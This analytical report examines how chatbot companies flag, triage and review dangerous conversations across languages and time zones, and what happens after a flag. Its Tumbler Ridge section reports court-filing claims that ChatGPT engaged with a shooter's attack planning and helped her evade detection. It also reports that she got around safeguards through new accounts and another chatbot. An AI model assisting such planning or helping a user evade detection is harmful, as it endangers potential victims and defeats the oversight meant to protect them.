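Local knowledge matters even more when a chatbot user is in danger. Suppose a reviewer in Lisbon reads that someone in São Paulo is about to hurt himself. Both speak Portuguese, but Brazilians normally call 192 for an ambulance, not Portugal's 112. The reviewer would also need to know which crisis line answers at that hour and how a foreign company can reach the local police. In a country that outlaws homosexuality, for example, calling the police could put a suicidal gay teenager in greater danger.

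Companies can write down much of this local knowledge in advance. For each country, a company could keep a page with emergency numbers, crisis lines, police contacts and the kinds of cases in which involving the authorities might do harm. This would help a reviewer who doesn't know the country, and it is much cheaper than hiring someone in every country. It can't replace a feel for slang or politics, which change faster than anyone can update a manual.

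Time zones also separate people who share a language. At 9 p.m. in Mexico City it is 4 or 5 a.m. in Madrid, so a Spanish-language team based only in Spain would be asleep for most of the Mexican evening. A second team in Mexico would cover those hours and add reviewers who know the country. Spanish is therefore easier to cover without night shifts than Tamil, if the company is willing to hire on both sides of the Atlantic.

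Hiring locally and adapting the rules to each country also have drawbacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that rules based on local norms can silence people who challenge those norms, for example on women's rights or homosexuality. Moderators also found it hard to remember which interpretation of the rules applied in which country. A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping the same basic rules about what users may say everywhere, and using local knowledge to work out what a message means and how to get help.

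### What AI companies disclose

No AI company appears to have published how many people review its conversations in each language, or where those people work. OpenAI's public account of its monitoring does not mention its reviewers' languages. In late 2025, EU law did not require OpenAI to provide a table like the one for social networks, because the duty applied to 22 very large platforms and two search engines, none of them OpenAI products.

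X is a partial exception because its chatbot, Grok, posts answers publicly on the platform. But X's figures cover moderators for the whole platform and don't show whether any of them check Grok's answers. A complaint from an Italian user about one of those answers might well go to X's only Italian-speaking moderator, or might not reach an Italian speaker at all.

AI companies may have far more fluent reviewers than outsiders realize. They could settle the question by publishing a short table that gives, for each language, the number of reviewers, the hours when at least one is on duty, and the share of cases that staff judge from translations. They could also divide the number of reviewers by the exact number of conversations in each language, a ratio that Tonneau and colleagues could only approximate.

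Public databases of AI incidents, such as the three that Popchanovska and colleagues studied, are a poor substitute for reviewers because they depend heavily on the press. No one seems to have published an estimate of how far they lean toward English-language news, though they probably do to some extent.

Differences in news coverage could distort incident databases. Suppose a chatbot fails equally often in English and Kiswahili, but journalists report one in 100 of the English failures and one in 1,000 of the Kiswahili ones. A database would contain ten English incidents for every one in Kiswahili. Researchers could look for this distortion by comparing each language's share of recorded incidents with its share of the chatbot's conversations. If Arabic made up 5% of conversations but only 0.5% of recorded incidents, missing reports would be a more likely explanation than the chatbot being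 ten times safer in Arabic.

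## What automated triage catches and misses

When software chooses which conversations people read, the results depend largely on how rare the danger is and how many reviewers are available.

### From ten million chats to a reading list

Triage usually runs in stages. A fast classifier scores every conversation, and a slower, more capable model rereads those with high scores to remove false alarms. The software then ranks those still flagged, and reviewers read from the top until their shift ends.

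Companies differ in how much they leave to the software. According to one of X's EU transparency reports, X either sends flagged posts to a reviewer or acts on them directly, depending on how accurate the model has been. For new kinds of abuse, X relies on simpler rules that look for typical patterns or keywords. Meta first runs a new classifier on live posts without letting it remove anything, and reviewers check what it would have done (Meta, 2025). After launch, both companies watch for unusual jumps in the number of removals or successful appeals.

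Hospitals may end up with a similar system. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI judges screen the output of medical chatbots and note-writing tools, and that people read only what the judges flag. It adds that the judges also need testing, separately for each kind of fault.

The threshold for sending a conversation to a human reviewer depends as much on staffing as on risk. Suppose a reviewer can read one conversation a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. Four reviewers on a Tuesday can read 1,920. If only two work on Sunday, the company has to raise the threshold until only 960 conversations pass, or leave the bottom half of the list unread. Either way, no one reads some conversations on Sunday that a reviewer would have read on Tuesday, even though they are just as dangerous.

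Ranking content in all languages in one list can do similar damage. If a classifier tends to score Swahili threats lower than equally serious English ones, the Swahili threats end up too far down the list for anyone to reach. A separate list for each language avoids this, as long as someone reads each list.

A list ordered by severity also hides faults that do a little harm in very many conversations, such as a chatbot's excessive flattery, because no single compliment would rank near the top. To catch such a fault, a company has to combine many weak signals. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model in three tools, which summarize hospital stays, write up appointments and draft discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely to cause alarm. Staff have to pool the errors from all three to see that the model drops information whenever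 the input is too long.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people have 10 million chats with a chatbot in a day, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A good classifier with 90% recall flags 900 of the dangerous chats. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 10,899 flags, of which about 8% are for dangerous chats.

Now suppose the classifier is weaker in another language with the same number of chats. Its recall there is 60% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%.

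| | Stronger language | Weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chats flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Dangerous chats missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless chats flagged | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Total flags | 10,899 | 50,595 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real) | 8% | 1.2% |
| Reviewers needed that day, at one minute a flag | 23 | 106 |

The weaker language needs more than four times as many reviewers, and they would still find fewer of the dangerous chats. It usually has fewer reviewers than the stronger language. If it had the same 23, they could read about a fifth of the flags. If they read the flags in random order, they would find around 130 of the 1,000 dangerous chats, compared with 900 in the stronger language.

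The general rule, where p is the share of chats that are dangerous, is:

precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

When p is one in 10,000, as here, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be real at 90% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in 11,000. Lowering the false-positive rate would also save the most work. Cutting the weaker language's rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would remove 40,000 flags a day, while raising its recall from 60% to 90% would add only 300, all of them dangerous chats the company would otherwise have missed.

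A second model that rereads the chats flagged by the first helps a great deal. Suppose it keeps 95% of the dangerous chats and clears 90% of the harmless ones. In the stronger language, reviewers then receive about 1,855 chats, 46% of them dangerous, and four people can read them all. However, the second model also clears 45 dangerous chats that the first had flagged.

But the second model will probably be worse in the weaker language too. If it keeps 80% of the dangerous chats in that language and clears 70% of the harmless ones, about 15,500 chats remain, and 3% of those are dangerous. The company needs 33 reviewers, who see only 480 of the original 1,000 dangerous chats. These rates are invented, but whenever both models have the same weakness, the second removes fewer of the first one's false alarms and loses more of the dangerous chats the first one caught.

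Overall accuracy, the share of all chats that a classifier labels correctly, shows almost none of this. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate on these chats (99.99%) than the good classifier (99.90%), which finds 900 dangerous ones.

### The accuracy that platforms report

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms have to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The common template introduced for the second half of 2025 asks for accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the overall figures for eight social networks:

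| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy can be a poor measure of how much automated triage catches. Facebook reported accuracy that rounded to 100% but recall of 52%, which means its software missed nearly half of what it should have caught.

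The platforms' recall figures are hard to compare because they don't seem to measure the same thing. YouTube probably calculated recall in an unusual way, since its figure, taken literally, would mean that its software caught about one in 670 of the user posts that broke its rules.

TikTok's 93.8% is also suspect. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives the same number, for the same period, as the share of violating content on which automated systems acted without prior human review. If TikTok counted only the content it eventually removed, the figure measures how TikTok divides the work between software and people, and leaves out every harmful video that neither found. Facebook may look worst among the more believable figures partly because it tried harder to count what it had missed.

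Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 but 91.8% for the second half, when the common template took effect. A change in the calculation is a more likely cause than a sudden drop in quality.

Under the template, platforms should also report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help most in identifying the languages that classifiers handle poorly. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn as covering 22 languages but elsewhere say that it reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute because a Turkish post in Berlin counts as German. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Without that information, a platform can't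 find out which languages its classifiers handle poorly.

### Removals that Facebook reversed

Before adopting the common template, Meta published a different measure, the share of automated removals it later reversed. In its Facebook report for the first half of 2025, which covers all 24 languages, this share for ordinary posts ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%.

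Most of the languages with the fewest reviewers did not have the highest rates, though Maltese, with a single reviewer, was an exception. The average rate was about 17% in the eight languages with more than 100 reviewers and under 11% in the other 16. Italian had 343 reviewers and a rate of 23.1%, while Irish had none and a rate of 6.3%.

A low reversal rate can mean either good software or a broken appeals process. Meta reverses a removal mostly when somebody appeals and a second review finds the mistake, and both may happen less often in a language that few of its staff can read. Facebook's software probably isn't better at Irish than at Italian, even if a smaller share of its Irish removals is reversed. Meta calls the rate only "directionally" useful and warns that it misses some errors and includes some reversals that didn't correct one.

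Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives an example that shows the limits of what outsiders can learn from such counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. So Meta was probably removing more innocent posts, but nobody outside the company could say how many, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

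Reversals can still set a minimum for the error rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that every genuine reversal is an error the platform has admitted, so the true number of errors can't be lower than the number of genuine reversals, regardless of who appeals. If R of D removals are reversed, and at most a share ε of those reversals are something other than admissions of error (goodwill gestures, for example), then the error rate is at least (1 − ε) × R ÷ D.

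In one example, a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3%, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. It kept its promise only if it made more than 36% of the reversals for reasons other than error. Posts that a platform leaves up and then removes after a user reports them give a similar minimum for the number of violations it missed.

The same reasoning applies to Facebook's language figures, which show how many of a fixed group of removals Meta later reversed. If the reversals were admissions of error, at least 23% of automated removals in Italian were wrong, and precision was no higher than about 94% in any language. Facebook then reported an overall precision of 96% for the second half of 2025. Meta could clarify whether the figures differ because its software improved, because the newer figure covers more than ordinary posts, or because many of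 the reversals were not admissions of error.

### Tests in more languages

An outsider can test a classifier by giving it comparable messages in several languages. *Think Outside the Data* cites a 2023 study by Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, which found that Google's Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring abusive comments, underestimated how toxic messages were in Swahili and Hindi but was more accurate on similar messages in English and German. A company that applied one threshold to all four languages would miss a larger share of toxic messages in Swahili and Hindi, and its reviewers might mistake the small number of flags for a low rate of abuse.

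For the same paper, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists, including four who had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The specialists described weaknesses at each stage of building a classifier. Companies often lack people who know the language and the place to label training examples. Some fill the gap with machine translations, old dictionaries or outdated Bible translations. Tools for measuring toxicity reflect Western assumptions about what is offensive.

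These interviews explain why classifiers fail in Tamil or Quechua, but they don't measure how often. Perspective is also an older kind of tool than the large language models that now do much of the rereading. A fair test of those models would use messages written and labeled by native speakers, because a test translated from English mostly measures how well the model handles translated English. It would also report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each language, since a model can have an excellent average over 50 languages and still fail badly in three of them.

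### Faster and more uniform

Software acts quickly, and usually in the same way everywhere. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analyzed 439 million moderation decisions that eight platforms reported to an EU database between September 2023 and January 2024. Platforms applied 99% of them across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions that applied in particular countries.

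Decisions that involved people took longer and more often applied to a single country. For TikTok in France, where people found more of the content themselves, the median delay was more than 30 days. For YouTube, it sometimes passed 100 days.

Platforms tend to give people the harder cases, including those that depend on one country's law, so software might not have decided the same cases as well in a few minutes. Some of the data is also unreliable. X claimed to moderate everything by hand on the day it found it, but its own transparency reports described automated tools. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content, so the study can't show whether people reviewed French more carefully than Estonian.

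Google Play does report languages, and its records show how automation can fill in for absent staff. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) tracked its moderation decisions in December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share fluctuated, often falling below 80% but coming close to 100% on weekends.

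The simplest explanation is that Google's German-speaking reviewers have weekends off, although the records don't show who was working or whether the weekend decisions were any worse. Google could check the quality of those decisions by having its reviewers go through a sample of Sunday's cases on Monday, without telling them what the software had decided.

### Security alerts

Security operations centers receive more alerts than their analysts can investigate, so they are an obvious place to use AI triage. Suppose a center gets 1,000 alerts a day, each takes an analyst five minutes, and one is for a real attack. A language model that reads every alert and closes 90% of them saves 75 hours of work a day. If it closes 5% of the alerts for real attacks, it misses one about every 20 days.

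That may still be a worthwhile tradeoff. An exhausted team that looks at every alert for a few seconds could easily miss more than one attack in 20. An intrusion also tends to set off several alerts. If an attack caused three, and the model had a 5% chance of dismissing each, it would dismiss all three only once in 8,000 attacks if the errors were independent. They aren't, because a model that mistakes one step of an attack for routine maintenance may well make the same mistake about the next two.

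Time saved is much easier to measure than attacks dismissed. In this example, analysts would have to reread about 18,000 closed alerts to find one real attack. Testing with simulated attacks takes less work. Many security teams already hire people to attack their systems as an exercise, and they could count how many of the resulting alerts the model closes. Buyers have reason to be wary if a vendor gives a figure for hours saved but not for attacks missed.

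AI companies could copy this test. Staff could write realistic conversations in which a user plans an attack or describes a delusion, have fluent speakers adapt them into other languages, and mix them in with the conversations that the classifiers score. A hundred such conversations in Tamil would give a rough estimate of the classifiers' recall in that language, though people rarely write exactly as testers imagine.

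### What the work does to reviewers

A reviewer who reads 480 flags a day finds about 40 dangerous chats in the stronger language of the earlier example, but only about six in the weaker language without the second model. In that weaker language, a reviewer could dismiss every flag without reading it and be right almost 99% of the time, so it takes unusual discipline to read the 400th flag as carefully as the first.

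In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target flagged malware that thieves were using to steal about 40 million card numbers. Staff looked at the alerts and decided they didn't need immediate follow-up. A large company's security staff may see a great many false alarms that resemble a real attack, so the decision may look more careless in hindsight than it was.

Better precision reduces the overload but creates a different problem, because reviewers start to trust software that is usually right. A "high risk" label at the top of a conversation can make an ambiguous sentence look sinister, while a low ranking makes skimming seem safe. Kellogg and colleagues list this automation bias among the risks of using AI in hospitals, along with overreliance and loss of skill, and suggest that developers experiment with ways to counter it.

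Deference also makes the company's own measurements less reliable. If reviewers tend to agree with the software, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the software is right. Agarwal and colleagues note that auditors of a moderation system generally share its rulebook, training and tools, so they too may repeat its mistakes. A company can test for deference by hiding the software's score from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. It can also mix in chats for which it already knows the right answer. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines occasionally show them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

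Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI tool to help spot them, and in 22% of those done without the tool after it was introduced. The drop is large enough to worry about, though the tool may not be the whole cause, because the study compared different patients at different times.

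Reviewers could lose their skills in a similar way. If they see only what a classifier selects, they get little practice at noticing trouble it misses, and they may find it hard to take over when it fails. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that health professionals regularly do important tasks without AI, partly so that a hospital can switch off a faulty model. A chatbot company might similarly give each reviewer an hour a week of randomly chosen conversations with no scores attached. Few would contain anything dangerous, but reviewers would learn what ordinary use looks like and might notice a new fault.

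### Replacing moderators

Some platforms have replaced moderators with software. In 2025, TikTok put hundreds of UK moderation jobs at risk as it moved to an AI-led strategy, according to The Media Leader.

TikTok does not appear to have published a comparison of moderation in the UK before and after the change. Its EU reports can't substitute for one, because the UK is outside the EU and the way TikTok reports accuracy changed in the same year. TikTok gave a figure of 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, and Mobile Marketing Reads reports about 112 million for the second half. The later total includes comments for the first time, so the increase doesn't show that the software became four times as effective.

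Meta's figures give a better idea of which jobs software can already do. Meta says automation accounted for 81% of the ordinary posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. By subject, the share was 99% for spam, 68% for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying, and 11% for violence and incitement. Spam looks much the same whoever sends it, but whether words count as a threat or an insult may depend on who is speaking to whom. In this respect, chatbot companies' most serious cases look more like threats than spam.

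That division may already be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that automated systems decide essentially every case within a defined area of moderation, unless the law requires a person to decide. They say people now mostly measure how well the software performs.

Meta has published one measured result that favors newer models. Nudity or sexual activity that broke its rules fell from 0.10–0.11% of what people viewed on Facebook at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models, which the company used to close gaps in enforcement.

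This is a drop of more than a quarter in six months, but Meta did not publish a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Nudity is an easy case for a global system because reviewers can usually judge it without knowing the language of the post. The same report puts the precision of Meta's enforcement worldwide at about 91% on Facebook, so roughly one action in 11 was a mistake. It gives no figure for the new models' performance in Tamil or Swahili.

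### Compared with nobody

Much of the evidence against automated triage concerns older tools. Perspective and the classifiers of 2023 learned from labeled examples in each language, and many languages had few. Large language models learn from text in many languages and can apply some of what they learn in English to the others. For example, OpenAI's search of past conversations for unknown faults worked across several languages. These models can also generate an explanation for each flag, which a reviewer can check.

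Many languages have no reviewers, but critics also tend to compare software with a fluent, well-rested reviewer. Suppose 1,000 people have dangerous chats in a language with no classifier and no reviewer, and 1% report it. The company receives ten reports, which it may not be able to read. The poor classifier in the earlier example would flag 600 of the 1,000 chats. Even if there were only enough reviewers to read a fifth of its flags, they would find around 130.

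A weak classifier can also do some good without reviewers if the company responds mildly, such as by showing a crisis line to everyone whose chat is flagged. About 600 people in danger would see it, along with 50,000 who didn't need it and could ignore it. Banning every flagged account would be far too harsh, since it would remove about 83 harmless users for each dangerous one.

The case for using software in neglected languages is strong even when it works badly there, but a company needs to know how badly before deciding what the software may do alone. One fluent reader can learn a good deal about this in two weeks. At 480 flags a day, the reader would check 4,800 flags in ten working days, and about 57 of them would be real if precision were 1.2%. That is enough to distinguish 1% precision from 10% and to identify the harmless phrases that cause most of the false alarms. This review can't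 show what the classifier missed, because the reader sees only what was flagged.

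## From alert to action

A classifier can flag a conversation within seconds, but the flag protects nobody until someone acts on it. That takes longer, because the flag waits in a queue, a reviewer has to read the conversation, somebody has to decide what to do, and the company then has to reach a person who can do it, such as an engineer, a parent or a police officer.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at 11 p.m. that she wants to hurt herself, and software flags the message at once. The flag sits in a queue for 40 minutes, a reviewer reads the conversation in four minutes, and the decision to alert her mother takes another six. The text message goes out at 11:50, but her mother is asleep and doesn't read it until 7 a.m. The company records a 50-minute response, although eight hours passed before her mother saw the alert. Without the queue, the text would have gone out at 11:10, and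 her mother would still have read it at 7. A phone call that woke her at 11:50 would have saved about seven hours.

Companies can also understate their time to detect by ending the measurement too early. Time to detect runs until someone recognizes a signal, so it includes the time an alert waits in the queue and the time someone takes to read it. A company that stops measuring when its software raises a flag will appear to detect problems almost instantly, even if the flag goes unread all weekend.

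### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The dead included five students and a teacher at a school.

The previous June, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations by the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar. The company banned her and staff debated whether to notify Canadian authorities, but OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. This account comes from BingX's *OpenAI weighed police alert in June 2025 after flagged chats*, a brief item on a cryptocurrency exchange's news feed, but court papers support the main point. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a California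 complaint alleging that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning," its threshold for a referral.

The failure was in OpenAI's decision after it detected the account, so better coverage at night or in other languages would have made no difference. Van Rootselaar's messages quoted in court are in English, people at OpenAI had discussed the account, and seven or eight months then passed before the attack.

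The ban achieved little. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) describes a court filing in which OpenAI quotes Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2025, four months after the ban, she asked ChatGPT, presumably from another account, for a list of everything it remembered about her, which she planned to pass on to a different chatbot. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT fell significantly in the months before the shooting, and that she told the chatbot she was using Grok to get around OpenAI's safety features.

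OpenAI has an obvious interest in drawing attention to a competitor, but its account, if right, strengthens the case for having called the police. A ban applies only to one company's product, and a user can move to another chatbot in a minute. The police could have looked into the person whichever chatbot she was using.

It is harder to judge how dangerous she looked in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) describes dozens of chats in which she made violent plans or imagined mass shootings, sometimes as role-play. It adds that she kept going when ChatGPT refused. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that logs quoted in a court filing show the chatbot helping her evade detection. Anyone reading these logs now knows about the shooting, but staff in June 2025 did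 not know it would happen and could not have seen the later conversations.

OpenAI's internal record of the decision would settle much of this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also asked a federal judge in San Francisco to keep the chat logs sealed, citing the police investigation, but the judge refused.

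### When to call the police

OpenAI's explanation may be accurate. An attack more than seven months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still reached a terrible result.

The rule also works poorly when the company bans the user. A company that keeps watching an account can wait to see whether a fantasy turns into a plan. After a ban, it can't see what the user does unless it finds her next account, and evidence of an imminent attack may appear in another company's logs or nowhere. The ban is therefore often the last good opportunity to decide on a referral. At that point, it would make more sense to ask whether she might seriously hurt someone in the coming year than whether she is about to do so this week.

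OpenAI says it has strengthened its referral rules since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Sam Altman has apologized publicly, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

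OpenAI's flexible criteria, published in April 2026, would help if the 2025 reviewers had been waiting for a stated target, means or date. But the criteria still call for an "imminent and credible risk" to others, so a similar case could fail again just because the risk did not seem imminent. OpenAI also said that after banning a user, it closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, which addresses the other weakness the case exposed.

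A lower threshold for referring accounts to the police can catch more attackers, but it also refers more people who won't attack anyone. Suppose reviewers discuss 2,000 violent accounts a year, and two of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers 200 accounts, including one of the two attackers, while a looser rule refers 1,000 and includes both. These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare among people who write about violence that any real rule would involve a similar trade-off.

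The looser rule finds one more attacker but produces 800 more referrals. If each takes ten hours of police time, that is 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five officers. That time would be well worth spending to stop a mass shooting, if the police could stop it once they knew. They might find no crime to charge, but they could still visit the person, ask about guns and warn the school.

Some of the other 799 people would have only written a violent story or had one bad night, and would still find officers at the door. These visits can be dangerous, especially for someone who is delusional. Police killed one distressed ChatGPT user in April 2025.

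Companies can also give the police information after a crime, which is less controversial. OpenAI says it shared relevant chats after a shooting at Florida State University. Such information may help convict someone, but it comes too late to protect the victims.

### Telling a parent or a friend

A company worried about a user's safety can also alert someone who knows them. OpenAI has built two systems to do this in cases of possible self-harm. In each, software flags a conversation, a small team of trained people reviews it, and a notice goes out only if the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious.

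The first is for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that parents who link their account to their child's receive these alerts unless they opt out. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers that better than staying silent. When it launched the system in September 2025, it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached.

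The second, for adults, began in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the exchange. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief email, text or in-app notification saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The notification includes advice on how to talk about it, but no quotations from the chat.

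ChatGPT therefore messages the user before anyone reviews the case. This adds no delay, and it may lead the user to call a friend without waiting for OpenAI. But it also warns users who don't want help. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether a notice would still go out if they did so during the review.

Neither system guarantees that the message reaches anyone in time. A software engineer on call usually has a backup who takes over if the first person doesn't answer. Trusted Contact allows only one person, and OpenAI describes no step to check whether that person has seen the notice. Adding a second contact and an automated phone call at night would probably save more time than speeding up the reviewers.

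Many people in danger will also never have named a trusted contact. Suppose 5% of them have one, the software flags 60% of those people, reviewers approve 90% of the flags, and half of the contacts see the notice in time. Of 10,000 people in danger, 135 would get help this way. If faster review raised the share of contacts who see the notice in time from 50% to 60%, 162 would get help. Doubling enrollment instead would raise the number to 270.

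### What "under one hour" means

OpenAI says it strives to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. That is an ambitious aim for a process that involves human judgment at any time of day, and it is more specific than anything OpenAI has published about its referrals to the police. The aim covers only the review, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how often it meets it. Nor does it appear to have published how many reviewers it has, what hours they work or which languages they cover, either for these cases or for its other monitoring. It does say that the network of physicians advising it has more than 260 members in 60 countries.

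It also matters whether the hour is an average or a limit. Suppose one reviewer works alone, cases arrive at random, and each takes ten minutes on average, with some much longer than others. If cases take up a share *b* of the reviewer's time, the average time from flag to decision is 10 ÷ (1 − *b*) minutes:

| Share of the reviewer's time taken up | Average time from flag to decision | Cases that take more than an hour |
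|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 30% |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 55% |
| 95% | 200 minutes | 74% |

At 80% utilization, the company could truthfully report an average time of under an hour even though three cases in ten took more than an hour. A manager may think someone who is idle a fifth of the time is underused, but giving that person a little more work makes everyone wait much longer.

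If four such reviewers share a queue, and each is still busy 80% of the time, the average falls from 50 minutes to about 18, and only 2% of cases take more than an hour. This is because a case rarely has to wait for all four to finish what they are doing.

But four reviewers who each read a different language can't share a queue in this way. A lone Tamil reader, or a lone reviewer at 4 a.m., will be slower than a large English-language team even if everyone has the same workload and is equally skilled. The EU's figures for social media let researchers compare the number of reviewers with the number of cases, but this comparison misses the disadvantage of small teams.

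The table also relies on the reviewer being able to keep up. OpenAI's small review team could not, according to the Pulitzer Center-supported investigation.

If the investigation is right, the delays could be far worse than in the table. When cases arrive faster than people can read them, the backlog grows every day. A team that can read 480 cases a day and receives 500 will have 600 waiting after a month, so a case at the back of the line waits more than a day. If the team receives 600 a day, the backlog after a month is 3,600, which is more than a week's work.

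A company can protect the most urgent cases by reading them first, and OpenAI may well review its self-harm alerts within an hour while other flagged conversations wait much longer. But reading urgent cases first works only if the software identifies them, and those it ranks too low wait longer than they would if reviewers read cases in the order they arrived.

### Testing whether alerts arrive

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users. The product's suicide safeguards failed to alert parents, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that promised guardrails did not work. Common Sense Media found failures in five key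 areas and rated the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

All three articles cover the same tests, so they count as one piece of evidence. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, and alarming results help its cause. But it had also advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement, so it was not determined to see them fail.

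A missing alert is serious but doesn't show what went wrong. The software may have missed the conversation, the flag may have been stuck in the queue, a reviewer may have dismissed it, or the alert may have gone to a spam folder. Reviewers may also have recognized the test, since an adult pretending to be a suicidal 14-year-old can sound unconvincing. Each explanation requires a different fix, and only OpenAI has the records to tell them apart.

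Small tests can't establish how often alerts fail, either. If testers staged ten crises and no alert arrived, the share of crises that produce an alert could still plausibly be as high as 26%. If they staged three and no alert arrived, it could be as high as 63%. Even so, parents who expect an alert nearly every time would have good reason to worry after three failures in a row.

A better test would measure coverage directly by staging the same conversations at noon on a Tuesday and at 4 a.m. on a Sunday, in English and in a language with few reviewers, and recording when each alert arrived. The staged emergencies would take reviewers' time away from real ones, so a hundred of them on a Sunday night could do harm. OpenAI could run the tests itself, spread them over several weeks, and let an outside auditor check the results.

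### Reading first or acting first

Requiring a person to approve each notice prevents many false alarms. A mistaken message to a parent or friend can reveal something very private, and OpenAI can't take it back, whereas it can restore a banned account on appeal. But waiting for approval also delays notices in real emergencies. Review also takes away some privacy because a stranger has to read the conversation, though this is usually less intrusive than telling a parent if the reviewer is bound by confidentiality.

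Human review doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child sexual abuse material, a human reviewer agreed, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

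Whether to act before review depends on how often the software is right. Let *p* be the share of flags that are real, *B* the benefit of a real notice arriving without the wait, and *C* the harm done by a false one that a reviewer would have stopped. If reviewers make no mistakes, acting first is better when:

*B* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If 8% of flags are real, as with the good classifier in the earlier example, acting before anyone reads the flag is justified only if avoiding the wait is worth at least 11.5 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. If a second model raises the share to 46%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. More accurate flagging therefore weakens the case for reading first. Longer waits also weaken it, because *B* is small when a review takes ten minutes and can be enormous when nobody will look until Monday.

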